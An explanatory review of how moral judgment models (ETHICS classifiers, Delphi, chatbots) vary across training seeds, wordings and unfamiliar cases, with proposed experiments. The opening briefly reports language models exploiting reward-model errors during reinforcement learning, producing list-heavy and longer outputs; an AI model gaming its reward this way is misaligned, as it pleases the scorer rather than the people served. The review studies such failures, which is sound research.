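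Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model so that its answers earn higher scores from a reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the answers as this training went on, especially when it allowed the language model to move far from its starting point. The training was pushing the language model toward answers unlike those that people had rated, which were therefore out of distribution for the reward models.

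A common remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several models. To see why it helps, suppose that each reward model's error on an answer has two parts:

error of model i = c + d_i

Here c is an error that all the models share and d_i is specific to model i. Averaging M models gives:

error of the average = c + (d_1 + … + d_M) / M

If the individual errors are independent and have the same variance, averaging five models cuts that variance to a fifth. Averaging does not change the shared error c.

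The results fit this account. In summarization at the largest model size, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the baseline model's 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. The judge was a bigger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may well have shared some of their faults. Another judge, not trained on those preferences, also rated the ensembles above single models.

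The ensemble did not remove errors that its members shared. In the human data on helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the outputs were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same mistaken way far from the training data, so the ensemble gives no sign of uncertainty. An ensemble of moral judgment predictors could thus flag the lethal injection as a disputed case if its members disagreed, but if every member had learned to excuse people who sound sorry, the ensemble would excuse them with high confidence.

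A follow-up suggests that even small changes in training can alter scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared ten reward models that shared one frozen language model and differed only in a final layer of about 2,000 parameters each. Their scores for the same answer varied substantially. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied, so the models do not differ only by a constant added to every score. Some may still use a wider scale than others. If one model scores two answers 2 and 1 and another scores them 8 and 4, the gaps differ but both models rank the first answer higher. The paper does not count how often the models ranked the answers differently.

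### How much of the spread is noise

The main challenge to experiments of this kind comes from *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023), which examines whether a lucky seed produces a better model or only a better score. Jordan trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. With the longest training, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second. Nearly all the variation was finite-sample noise, which depends on the images that happen to be in the test set. Jordan estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar photographs, the runs' accuracies would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

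There were two exceptions. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object. The true standard deviation was 0.257 points on the sketches and 0.034 on ordinary photographs, so chance made a real difference once the test no longer resembled the training data. The second exception was a large version of BERT, whose true accuracy varied by about 2 points between fine-tuning runs even on familiar data, compared with 0.2 points for the smaller version.

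A model's accuracy can stay stable across seeds while its verdicts on individual cases change. Of the networks, 36.2% classified one CIFAR-10 photograph correctly, 60.7% classified another correctly, and 21.8% got both right, almost exactly the share expected if the two results were unrelated. Errors on different images varied independently from run to run, so they cancelled out over thousands of images. Jordan's result therefore undermines claims that one seed is better than another on familiar data, but networks trained with different seeds still disagree about individual cases.

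It also provides a way to tell scattered flips from a difference in rules. Let ε_i be the share of runs that get case i wrong. If errors on different cases are independent, then over a test of n cases:

variance of accuracy between runs = (1/n²) × the sum of ε_i(1 − ε_i)

Each term in the sum is at most 1/4, so the standard deviation is at most 1/(2√n). Any larger spread means that errors on different cases are positively correlated, as they would be if different runs had learned different rules.

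The BERT results illustrate both possibilities. Accuracy on the swapped sentences had a standard deviation of 17 points. Independent errors could produce a spread that large only in a test of fewer than nine sentences. HANS has far more, so the runs differed systematically in how they handled swaps. On the ordinary test, the 100 runs spanned 1.2 points, and a related formula of Jordan's implies that noise alone would produce a range of about that size or slightly larger.

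Moral test sets are often small, so noise matters more there. For tests with two possible verdicts that come from the same source as the training data, Jordan derives a simple estimate:

variance of accuracy between runs ≈ error rate / 2n

With an error rate of 20%, this gives:

| Test cases | Standard deviation between runs | Gap that 95% of pairs of runs stay within |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 points | 12.4 points |
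| 200 | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | 2.8 points |
| 3,885 (the ordinary ETHICS commonsense test) | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |

If two models trained with different seeds score 76% and 86% on 50 moral dilemmas, the gap is not evidence that one learned a better rule. This conclusion assumes a kind of calibration in which, for example, about 30% of the cases that 30% of runs call wrong are actually labeled "wrong". Nothing guarantees this for unfamiliar moral cases, and disputed cases may have no agreed label. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing the models' verdicts with each other instead of with labels.

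### The missing moral experiment

A search found no study that retrains a moral judgment predictor with different seeds and compares its verdicts case by case. The nearest candidate is *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), which fine-tuned models on ETHICS and on recordings of brain activity. Its 35 runs of BERT-base averaged 57.0% on the ordinary commonsense test, and the best reached 73.7%. Runs with scores this far apart are not near-equal models, so differences between their verdicts would partly reflect how well each had learned the task. The runs may also have differed in more than their seeds. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) lists five seeds for a BERT classifier, but that classifier sorts examples by the moral value at stake, such as care or loyalty, and does not judge acts.

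Compute is not much of an obstacle. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* reports 450 fine-tuning runs in 292 hours, or about 40 minutes per run. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their pretrained models, five at each size, so a team could also vary the pretraining seed without doing any pretraining itself. Fine-tuning the five models of one size 12 times each on the ETHICS commonsense stories would give 60 models.

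Sixty runs is a reasonable number because rare verdicts are easy to miss. If a share p of all possible runs would give the minority verdict on a case, the chance that M independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^M. With 60 runs, the team would have a 95% chance of seeing a verdict that only one run in 20 produces. Differences caused by chance in pretraining are harder to detect. If one pretraining in ten led to a different verdict, five pretrainings would miss it 59% of the time.

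The team should fix every setting in advance using stories held out from the training data, because the ETHICS researchers already used the ordinary test set to choose their settings. It should then discard runs with clearly lower accuracy. At an error rate of 10%, noise in the ordinary test score has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so a cutoff one point below the median would rarely exclude a run by chance. A few repeat runs with the same seed would show how much variation comes from the hardware and software, which do not always reproduce a run exactly.

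The models would then judge three groups of about 400 cases each:

- ordinary held-out stories
- probe cases on which two named rules give opposite verdicts, such as a lethal injection that the patient has begged for
- control cases with the same settings and vocabulary on which both rules agree, such as a lethal injection given to a patient who wants to live

With 400 cases, the measured disagreement rate would be within about 3 percentage points of the true rate if that rate were 10%, and within about 5 if it were 50%. If the models disagreed on the probes but agreed on the controls, unfamiliar words about hospitals and injections could not explain the disagreement. The team should also write each case in several ways, because a model that changes its verdict when "begged" becomes "pleaded" has not applied either rule, and disagreement between such models would be weak evidence of what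 they had learned.

The most informative result would be the pattern of verdicts across the probes. For each model, the team would compute the share of probes it classifies as wrong. If verdicts flipped independently from case to case, these shares would have a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points across the 60 models. If half the models had learned that killing is wrong and the other half had learned that killing a person who wants to live is wrong, the shares on the mercy killings would be near 100% for the first half and near 0% for the second. The team could then add a few hundred mercy killings to the training data, all labelled according to one rule, and retrain with the same seeds. A sharp fall in disagreement on new mercy killings would indicate that the original labels did not contain enough evidence to determine which rule the models learned.

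## ETHICS and Delphi tested beyond their training data

The closest substitutes for that experiment are researchers' tests of finished predictors on cases unlike the training data. Testing one model can show that it generalises poorly, for instance if it classifies an atrocity as acceptable, but every retrained model might make the same mistake. To show that training did not determine the verdict, researchers need a second model that has about the same held-out accuracy but judges the same cases differently. The published results for ETHICS and Delphi include a few such pairs, although the models in each pair differ in more than their random seeds.

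### Ordinary and hard ETHICS stories

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on the commonsense stories. BERT-large is a larger version of BERT-base, RoBERTa-large has the same design as BERT-large but learned from about ten times as much text, and ALBERT-xxlarge is a redesign that uses memory more sparingly. The team also tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, by putting 8 or 32 labelled examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. The simplest baseline averages numerical representations of a story's words, so it ignores their order. Each model took both the ordinary test and the Hard Test, on which guessing would score 50%:

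| Model | Ordinary test | Hard Test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 62.9% | 44.0% | 18.9 points |
| GPT-3, not fine-tuned | 73.3% | 66.0% | 7.3 points |
| BERT-base | 86.5% | 48.7% | 37.8 points |
| BERT-large | 88.5% | 51.1% | 37.4 points |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.4% | 63.4% | 27.0 points |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 85.1% | 59.0% | 26.1 points |

ALBERT-xxlarge was 1.4 points behind BERT-base on the ordinary test and 10.3 points ahead on the Hard Test. Anyone choosing between them by ordinary test accuracy would have picked BERT-base, which did no better than guessing on the Hard Test. By Jordan's estimate, two runs of the same pipeline with the ordinary test's error rate and size would usually score within about 1.2 points of each other, so the 1.4-point gap is barely larger than noise, while the 10.3-point gap is far too large to be noise.

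The team trained each model with several combinations of settings and reported its best score on each test. The two scores in a table row may therefore come from different runs, so perhaps no single BERT-base model scored both 86.5% and 48.7%.

How often BERT-base and ALBERT-xxlarge disagreed depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Their error rates are consistent with disagreement on 1.4% to 28.4% of the ordinary test, and on 10.3% (408 of 3,964 stories) to 92.3% of the Hard Test. Finding the actual rates would require each model's prediction for each story, which anyone could produce by fine-tuning both models again on the public dataset.

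Counting every case where the two models give conflicting verdicts would not show why they conflict, because the models differ in both architecture and pretraining. The reversal in their ranking is good evidence that accuracy on the ordinary test is a poor predictor of accuracy on the Hard Test. It is evidence of underspecification only if the pipeline leaves the choice of pretrained model open, as it would for a team with no prior reason to prefer one.

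### How the filter chose the hard stories

The team chose the hard stories by adversarial filtering, which reserves the examples on which certain models perform worst. The filter models were distilBERT and distilRoBERTa, compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

This choice may have put models related to the filter models at a disadvantage. Suppose a filter model misclassifies 15 stories out of 100, and those 15 become the hard test. Two new models also misclassify 15 of the 100 stories each. One is closely related to the filter and repeats 12 of its mistakes, so it gets 3 of the hard stories right and scores 20%. The other repeats 6 of the mistakes, so it gets 9 right and scores 60%. Their scores on the hard test differ only because one shares more mistakes with the filter.

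The ETHICS scores partly fit this explanation. The two BERT models' scores fell most. GPT-3's fell least, and it is unrelated to either filter model and saw only the training stories in its prompt. But RoBERTa-large is also related to a filter model, and its score fell by about as much as ALBERT-xxlarge's. Word averaging is unrelated to either filter model, yet its score still dropped to 44.0%, clearly worse than guessing. This suggests that many of the hard stories contain words that usually accompany the opposite verdict, such as cheerful language about a cruel act. The lower Hard Test scores therefore seem to reflect some real weakness in the models, along with an unknown effect from their similarity to the filter models.

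The team drew the ordinary test from the stories left after removing the hardest ones, so the ordinary scores overstate every model's accuracy. On the two tests pooled, BERT-base gets 67.4% of the stories right and ALBERT-xxlarge gets 71.9%. The pooled set contains too many hard stories to represent what the workers and the forum produced, so accuracy on a random sample of their stories would probably lie between the pooled and the ordinary scores.

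### Small edits to moral stories

A person, rather than a model, can choose the difficult cases. One way is to build a contrast set by changing each existing example as little as possible, usually so that the correct label changes too. Fitzgerald (2024) did this for the Moral Stories dataset in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*. Each story in the dataset has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, a character's intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence (*Moral Stories*, 2020).

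Fitzgerald tested a classifier built on RoBERTa that labels actions in these stories as moral or immoral. It got 99.55% of 2,000 original examples right. Fitzgerald then edited a few hundred examples in four ways:

| Edit | Examples | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant or misleading norm | 333 | unchanged | 98.2% |
| Different names or genders | 324 | unchanged | 100% |
| Wording that praises or condemns the act | 328 | unchanged | 71.7% |
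| Different facts | 188 | reversed | 51.6% |

In one factual edit, Fitzgerald changed a child's gifts to classmates from cigarettes to candy cigarettes. Another edit changed "gaining weight" to "losing weight".

The classifier was right about nearly all the original examples, and these edits reversed the correct label, so a classifier that ignored the edits would have scored close to zero. Its 51.6% accuracy therefore implies that it changed its verdict, as it should have, in about half the cases, which isn't quite the same as guessing. It did worst on edits that replaced an object, as with the cigarettes, getting 6 of 23 right.

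The edits to wording caused the opposite problem, because the classifier responded to changes that should make no difference, such as the praise in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". Accuracy on examples with such direct praise or blame fell to 77.1%. Fitzgerald sees some success in this, because it suggests that the classifier's labels are connected to the ordinary meaning of "moral". But a classifier that responds to praise for a shooting and misses the difference between tobacco and candy is relying partly on how people describe acts. Subtler changes of wording lowered accuracy to 59.4%, but this figure is harder to interpret because, as Fitzgerald concedes, some of them might change a human's verdict. For example, "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children" arguably describes a different act from throwing away children's clothes.

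The misleading norms had almost no effect. Fitzgerald suggests that norms matter more during training than when the classifier gives a verdict, much as people who have formed good habits need no reminder that stealing is wrong. Alternatively, the classifier may apply the norms most common in its data, whatever norm it receives. Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) also used Moral Stories to study norms that depart from the mainstream, and report that current language models have an intrinsic bias.

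Fitzgerald's results are suggestive but imprecise. They came from a four-week project for an AI alignment course. With 188 factual edits, sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points in either direction, and a group of 23 supports only a rough conclusion. The classifier's input also included each action's consequence. If an edit changed cigarettes to candy but left the original consequence in place, the classifier received conflicting evidence, and its mistake would be more understandable.

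The experiment tested only one classifier, so it could not detect underspecification. Testing a second classifier with 99.5% accuracy would take little extra work and would show whether both fail on the same edits.

### Checks that need no labels

Some changes to a scenario can reveal a mistake without a panel of labellers. Changing a name should not affect whether an act is wrong, and winning more money should not be less pleasant. Hendrycks and colleagues found failures of both kinds.

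Their BERT-base model gave a 55% probability that a narrator did wrong by advising Lauren to get sterilised "to improve the gene pool". When they changed Lauren to Ruth, the probability fell to 46%, which reversed the verdict. For an unnamed woman, the probability was 37% when the narrator advised her and 63% when the narrator commanded her. The difference between advising and commanding is at least defensible, since a command puts more pressure on someone. The effect of the name was small and reversed the verdict only because the probability was already close to 50%.

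The examples about money come from the part of ETHICS devoted to well-being. Workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved. The model assigns a number U(s) to each scenario s, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(U(s1) − U(s2)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

for each pair in which people ranked s1 as more pleasant than s2. The quantity σ(U(s1) − U(s2)) is the probability that the model gives to s1 being the more pleasant. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

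RoBERTa-large ranked 79.5% of the ordinary test pairs correctly. The team also gave it scenarios of their own, and its scores imply these probabilities:

| Scenario with the higher score | Scenario with the lower score | Probability that the first is more pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100,000 (15.2) | Winning $101,000 (14.9) | 57% |
| Winning $100,000 (15.2) | Winning $101,101 (11.5) | 98% |
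| My cup is half full (0.2) | My cup is half empty (−1.7) | 87% |
| Seeing lots of starving people in Nigeria (−7.8) | Seeing one starving child there (−10.9) | 96% |

The model's prediction in the first row is close to a toss-up, but in the second it is confidently wrong. The training data may include few labelled pairs that differ only in the exact sum of money. If so, the loss would do little to make the model order such sums correctly. Retrained copies might then order them differently from one another, which would be a small and harmless case of underspecification. Or the copies might all give $101,101 a low score because the number looks unusual.

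Hendrycks and colleagues also gave the model a version of the trolley problem, in which the narrator can pull a lever so that a train hits one person instead of three. Pulling the lever scored −4.6 and leaving it alone scored −7.9, a result they describe as "in keeping with utilitarianism". This is weak evidence that the model learned a utilitarian rule. The training labels concern what is pleasant for the person in the scenario, and people can find an act less distressing without thinking it right. A model that strongly prefers $100,000 to $101,101 could also give the utilitarian answer to one trolley case by accident.

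BERT-base and GPT-3 are more closely matched in ordinary accuracy on the well-being test than BERT-base and ALBERT-xxlarge are on the commonsense stories. BERT-base ranked 73.4% of ordinary pairs correctly and GPT-3 ranked 73.7%. On the hard pairs, which came from the same workers but were selected by a filter, BERT-base got 44.9% and GPT-3 got 64.8%, a gap of 19.9 points. The filter probably accounts for part of this gap, since it used distilBERT, a relative of BERT-base. BERT-base and GPT-3 also differ greatly in size, pretraining and how they learned the task.

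### How Delphi learned its verdicts

Delphi is much larger than the fine-tuned ETHICS models, and Jiang and colleagues tested it more widely. They started from UNICORN, a version of the 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that had already been trained to answer common-sense questions. They used it because moral verdicts often depend on knowing how the world works. Deciding whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing about live wires.

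Delphi's developers then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments they assembled from four existing datasets. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry, which contains short verdicts about everyday conduct. Another 144,000 come from Moral Stories, 28,000 from Social Bias Frames (a dataset about offensive posts), and 21,000 from the short ETHICS stories.

The number of separate human judgments is smaller than 1.7 million. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) show how one story can become several training examples in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, an earlier version of the Delphi paper. In one story, Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags after failing a test. The dataset includes the act alone, the act with its situation, and the act with its situation and intention, each as a statement and as a question. For verdicts such as "it is kind to protect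 the feelings of others", the researchers also generated an opposite, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and labelled it false.

In yes/no mode, Delphi accepts or rejects a moral statement. In free-form mode, it classifies an act as positive, negative or discretionary, meaning up to the individual, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". Its overall score of 92.8% is the average of two human evaluations, in which crowdworkers found 91.2% of its free-form phrases and 94.3% of its yes/no answers plausible. Its free-form classifications matched the original three-way labels only 80.4% of the time. Merging "positive" and "discretionary" into one class raised the match rate to 93.5%, so many of the mismatches were about whether an act is good or merely allowed. Two models that differ mostly on that question would score almost the same on the two-way measure.

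Jiang and colleagues trained a model on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank, roughly 1,700 examples, and it reached 86.9% accuracy. Training on the full set raised this to 93.2%. Most of the accuracy must therefore have come from what the model had learned before it saw the Norm Bank and from patterns that a small sample of labels can reveal. The remaining examples could still have greatly changed its verdicts on unusual cases, because such cases have little effect on average accuracy.

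### Familiar acts in new combinations

To test Delphi beyond the Norm Bank, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple acts. According to Delphi, speaking loudly in a library is rude, but it is okay if the library is on fire, and rude again if the speaker lied about the fire. Delphi also labels ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but as okay after a fight with that friend.

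Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right about 88.7% of these situations, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3 with 30 examples in its prompt. When an added detail changed people's verdict on a simple act, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it moved by a matching amount. These results are better evidence than the held-out score that Delphi does more than react to single words, since "fire" appears in both the acceptable and the rude version of the library case.

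The type of training examples mattered as well as the number. Jiang and colleagues trained one model only on simple acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that also included acts with details, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second model scored 89.7% and the first 87.1%, although the second had a training set one-seventh the size. Examples with details can distinguish between rules that give the same verdict on simple acts, just as boxing and dentistry distinguish a rule about harm from a rule about consent.

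However, the 259 situations are new combinations of familiar material, such as phone calls, lawnmowers, funerals and soy milk, and most people would judge them the same way. Delphi's success on them does not indicate what it would output for a mercy killing, where some of the details that matter favor the act and others count against it.

### Human rights and local customs

A larger test used the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers wrote 38 templates and combined each with 213 social identities in turn, which gave 8,094 prompts such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every failure to affirm a right as an error. Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the prompts, or about 105.

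The overall error rate was 1.3%, but these errors were concentrated in a few groups. The rate was 6.07% for socioeconomic identities, such as poor or homeless people, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. There were also errors for some privileged groups, including wealthy people.

The researchers then reworded the prompts to say how the world ought to be, as in "poor people should have the right to own property". The error rate fell to 0.2%, or about 16 prompts. This suggests that Delphi treated many of the original prompts partly as factual statements. A person might also hesitate over a claim that people in North Korea have a certain right, because the government does not respect it. One of the templates states that a group is "held in slavery and servitude", which is a factual claim. Much of the original 1.3% error rate may reflect uncertainty about what was being asked rather than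 a mistaken view about who deserves rights. The remaining errors, such as those about homeless people, are harder to explain this way, and the researchers attribute them to biases in the data.

Delphi's mistakes about local customs look more like a structural failure than underspecification. It correctly called a kiss on the cheek a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it called eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean. The Norm Bank mostly records the judgments of educated white Americans, so retraining Delphi on it would be unlikely to correct the mistake.

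Talat and colleagues, as summarised by Fitzgerald, object to the whole project. They argue that Delphi's makers treated ethics as a fixed set of benchmarks, even though communities continually revise their norms through debate and dissent. On this view, a predictor can at best describe what one group thought at one time. Delphi's phrasing hides this limit, because "you should do your homework" sounds like a fact about what is right, but the evidence supports only "these annotators think doing homework is good".

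Jiang and colleagues reply that research in law, anthropology and psychology has found important similarities between people's moral systems, so there is some moral consensus for a model to learn. They accept that norms differ between societies and change over time, and they describe Delphi as an experiment that is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Their reply is a fair defence of predicting judgments on which people widely agree, but it helps less with disputed cases. The objection about phrasing would apply even if retrained copies of Delphi agreed perfectly, because their answers could still reflect only what a group of Americans thought.

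Jiang and colleagues also mention a study by Fraser and colleagues that systematically probed Delphi's knowledge of moral principles. Such probing can help identify the rule that one model learned, but it can't show whether another training run would have led to the same rule.

### Genocide that creates jobs

Delphi's most striking failures involve terrible acts done for attractive purposes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes makes mistakes people rarely make, and give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as a query that requires weighing a benefit against a vast harm. Users of the public demo tried many such queries, which are rare in the Norm Bank.

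The researchers show that Delphi classed "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. On their own, "mass genocide" was negative and "achieve a greater good" was positive. Delphi also classed two paraphrases of the full query as negative, including "mass genocide in the name of the greater good". The verdict therefore depended on the exact words. Delphi had evidently not learned a rule that good purposes excuse genocide, since that rule would have excused the paraphrases too.

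One of their remedies, Delphi-Hybrid, uses such inconsistencies to correct the verdict. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the query into parts and uses GPT-3 to write paraphrases.
2. It collects Delphi's verdict on the query, each part and each paraphrase, and adds verdicts from rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill".
3. It links every pair of verdicts that contradict each other.
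4. It discards some verdicts to reduce the contradictions and takes a majority vote among the rest.

The fourth step is an optimisation problem. Let x_i be 1 if the system keeps verdict i and 0 if it discards it, and let w_i be the verdict's weight. For each contradictory pair, x_ij can be 1 only if the system discards at least one of the two verdicts. The system chooses the values that maximise

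the sum of w_i x_i over all verdicts + the sum of x_ij over all contradictory pairs

Discarding a verdict lowers the score by the verdict's weight and raises it by one point for each contradiction removed. Delphi's verdicts on the query and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while those on the parts and those from the rules have a weight of 1. The system therefore discards Delphi's original verdict only if it contradicts at least three of the remaining verdicts. At exactly three, keeping and discarding it score equally. In the genocide example, the verdicts on the paraphrases and on the phrase "mass genocide" were negative, as were those from several rules, so the final verdict was negative.

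Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult queries from the demo and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. It also lets users trace which verdicts contributed to the result. But it works partly by adding moral commitments that were not in the labels. The researchers chose Gert's rules to show that the method is feasible, and say that other rules could replace them. For the dying man who begs for a lethal injection, a rule against killing and a rule about relieving pain could give opposite verdicts. The choice of rules and weights might then determine the system's output without showing which rule the Norm Bank supported.

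### Two versions of Delphi with almost the same score

The other remedy, Delphi+, uses more labels. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries from the public demo, mostly about race, gender and other social identities, and asked at least three annotators to check Delphi's answer to each. They then trained a new model on the Norm Bank and the roughly 200,000 resulting examples. Errors fell from 1.3% to 0.7% on the original human-rights prompts and from 0.2% to 0.1% on the prompts with "should".

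The improvement barely lowered held-out accuracy. In figures from Jiang and colleagues, Delphi+ was within 0.3 points of Delphi on every automatic measure for the Norm Bank. Its three-way accuracy was 80.2%, against Delphi's 80.4%, and both scored 98.0% on yes/no classification. The Norm Bank scores thus gave almost no reason to prefer one model to the other, although Delphi made nearly twice as many errors about human rights. If those errors had come from Norm Bank labels that favored them, as the forum's votes favored remorse in the earlier example, correcting them should have lowered accuracy more.

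This is the closest that the published results on Delphi come to demonstrating underspecification. Delphi+ is a better model with nearly the same score, but it learned from extra labels, so it doesn't show that another training run on the Norm Bank alone would produce such a model. The difference is also small, at 0.6% of the prompts, or about 49 cases. Delphi and Delphi+ may have disagreed on more than that if Delphi+ made some new errors while correcting old ones.

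Jiang and colleagues trained a third version that would allow a cleaner comparison. They trained it on the same Norm Bank but started directly from T5-11B, without the extra training on common-sense questions. It also scored within 0.3 points of Delphi on every automatic measure. Testing both on the human-rights prompts, the genocide queries and a set of mercy killings would show whether two models trained on the same moral labels, with nearly the same accuracy, give different verdicts on unfamiliar cases.

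## How far general-purpose language models agree on moral cases

Most recent evidence about machine moral judgment comes from general-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers do not have to train these models themselves. They describe a case in a prompt, ask for a verdict and compare the answers. Collecting 3,000 answers from five companies' models takes about an hour and costs about $30, according to Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*

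Disagreement between general-purpose language models is easy to find but harder to interpret, because the models differ in their pretraining text, size, design, fine-tuning, and the written principles that their developers train them to follow. This disagreement is not underspecification in the strict sense, since one company's pipeline might lead to the same rule every time while another company's pipeline consistently leads to a different rule.

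Chance also affects the answers after training, so the same model can give different verdicts on the same prompt. A general model usually writes its answer by drawing each word or word fragment at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable ones.

### Noise, wording and stable differences

Suppose researchers give four models the case of the lethal injection in three wordings. The dying man "begs" for the injection in one and "pleads" for it in another, and in the last the friend tells the story. The facts are the same throughout. The researchers repeat each prompt 100 times and count how often each model outputs "wrong". These numbers are invented:

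| Model | "Begs" | "Pleads" | Friend tells the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 97 | 99 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 52 | 49 | 50 |
| D | 97 | 95 | 4 |

Models A and B disagree consistently across runs and wordings. Model C's verdicts vary at random whatever the wording, while Model D's depend on the wording. Asking each model only once could easily produce two verdicts of "wrong" and two of "not wrong", without any sign of why the models disagreed.

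The stable difference is the best evidence that two models learned different rules. Model C may have learned a rule under which the case is borderline. Model D's verdicts change with the narrator, so it has not applied either of the simple rules about killing, since neither depends on who tells the story.

### Asking the same question again

The largest of these comparisons by number of real dilemmas is *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025), which tested seven models on 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum that supplied the longer ETHICS stories. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers ran every model three times on every post, except GPT-4, which they ran twice to save money.

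They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. The correction for chance makes a large difference. Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79.2% of posts, so two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same mix of labels would match about 65% of the time. Its alpha across repeated runs was 0.37, which implies that it repeated its verdict on roughly 78% of posts.

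The other models gave more consistent answers across repeated runs. Alpha was 0.89 for Claude Haiku, 0.85 for GPT-4, 0.71 for Mistral, 0.65 for PaLM 2, 0.60 for GPT-3.5 and 0.41 for Gemma. Noise therefore ranged from small to substantial, even though all seven models ran at their default settings.

In their follow-up study, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four newer models on 2,939 posts from early 2025. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B fell in between.

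### Telling the same story differently

The follow-up study then measured how often the models' verdicts changed when a dilemma was rewritten. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each dilemma in 11 ways, and the four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the new versions. Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from a different viewpoint changed 24.3%. Adding a persuasive remark, such as a claim that everyone supported the narrator, changed 10.8%.

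Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own on the models' verdicts. The paper reports that this effect falls within the models' own noise, which is true on average, but GPT-4.1 gave inconsistent verdicts across repeated runs on only 3.9% of dilemmas and changed its verdict on 7.3% after surface edits. The noise figure also overstates how often a single new run would differ, because it counts every dilemma on which any of three runs differed. If the runs vary between only two verdicts, a new run would differ from the majority of the earlier three on between one third and two thirds as many dilemmas.

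The difference in verdicts between viewpoints is far too large to be noise, but it does not come from viewpoint alone, because the rewritten versions also dropped the forum's slang and its customary question. Across all the rewritten versions, 12.4% of verdicts changed. Of those changes, 58% altered whether the model blamed the narrator at all, and the rest were smaller, such as blaming both parties instead of only the narrator.

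A small change in wording can change the models' verdicts. In one dilemma, a man hesitates when his girlfriend, who often has severe anxiety after caffeine, asks him for a cup of Earl Grey, and she feels judged. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. People may also trust someone less who protests their innocence, so the change in verdict is not obviously a mistake. But a rule about harm or consent would not produce it, because he treats her the same way in both versions.

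Changes to the instructions had large effects too. On 100 unedited dilemmas, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict, and 22.5% changed when the researchers moved the same instructions to the part of the prompt reserved for the system's developer. The paper concludes that such choices matter more than anything in the story. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the instructions, because the researchers chose these 100 dilemmas to include equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. The most stable kind, which blamed only the other party, made up 55.6% of ordinary verdicts but only a quarter of this sample.

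When the models were not instructed to pick a verdict, they often gave supportive advice instead, and the share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. A user who describes a conflict to a chatbot may therefore get a much gentler answer than the same model would give in a benchmark.

Sensitivity to labels can look like a moral preference. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examines an experiment in which language models decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' choices and often reversed them. The original experiment had also distributed features such as age unevenly between the two options. If the option that spares the young appears more often as "Case 1", a model that merely favours "Case 1" will seem to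 favour the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the data, some apparent preferences disappeared.

### Distractions, pressure and the language of the prompt

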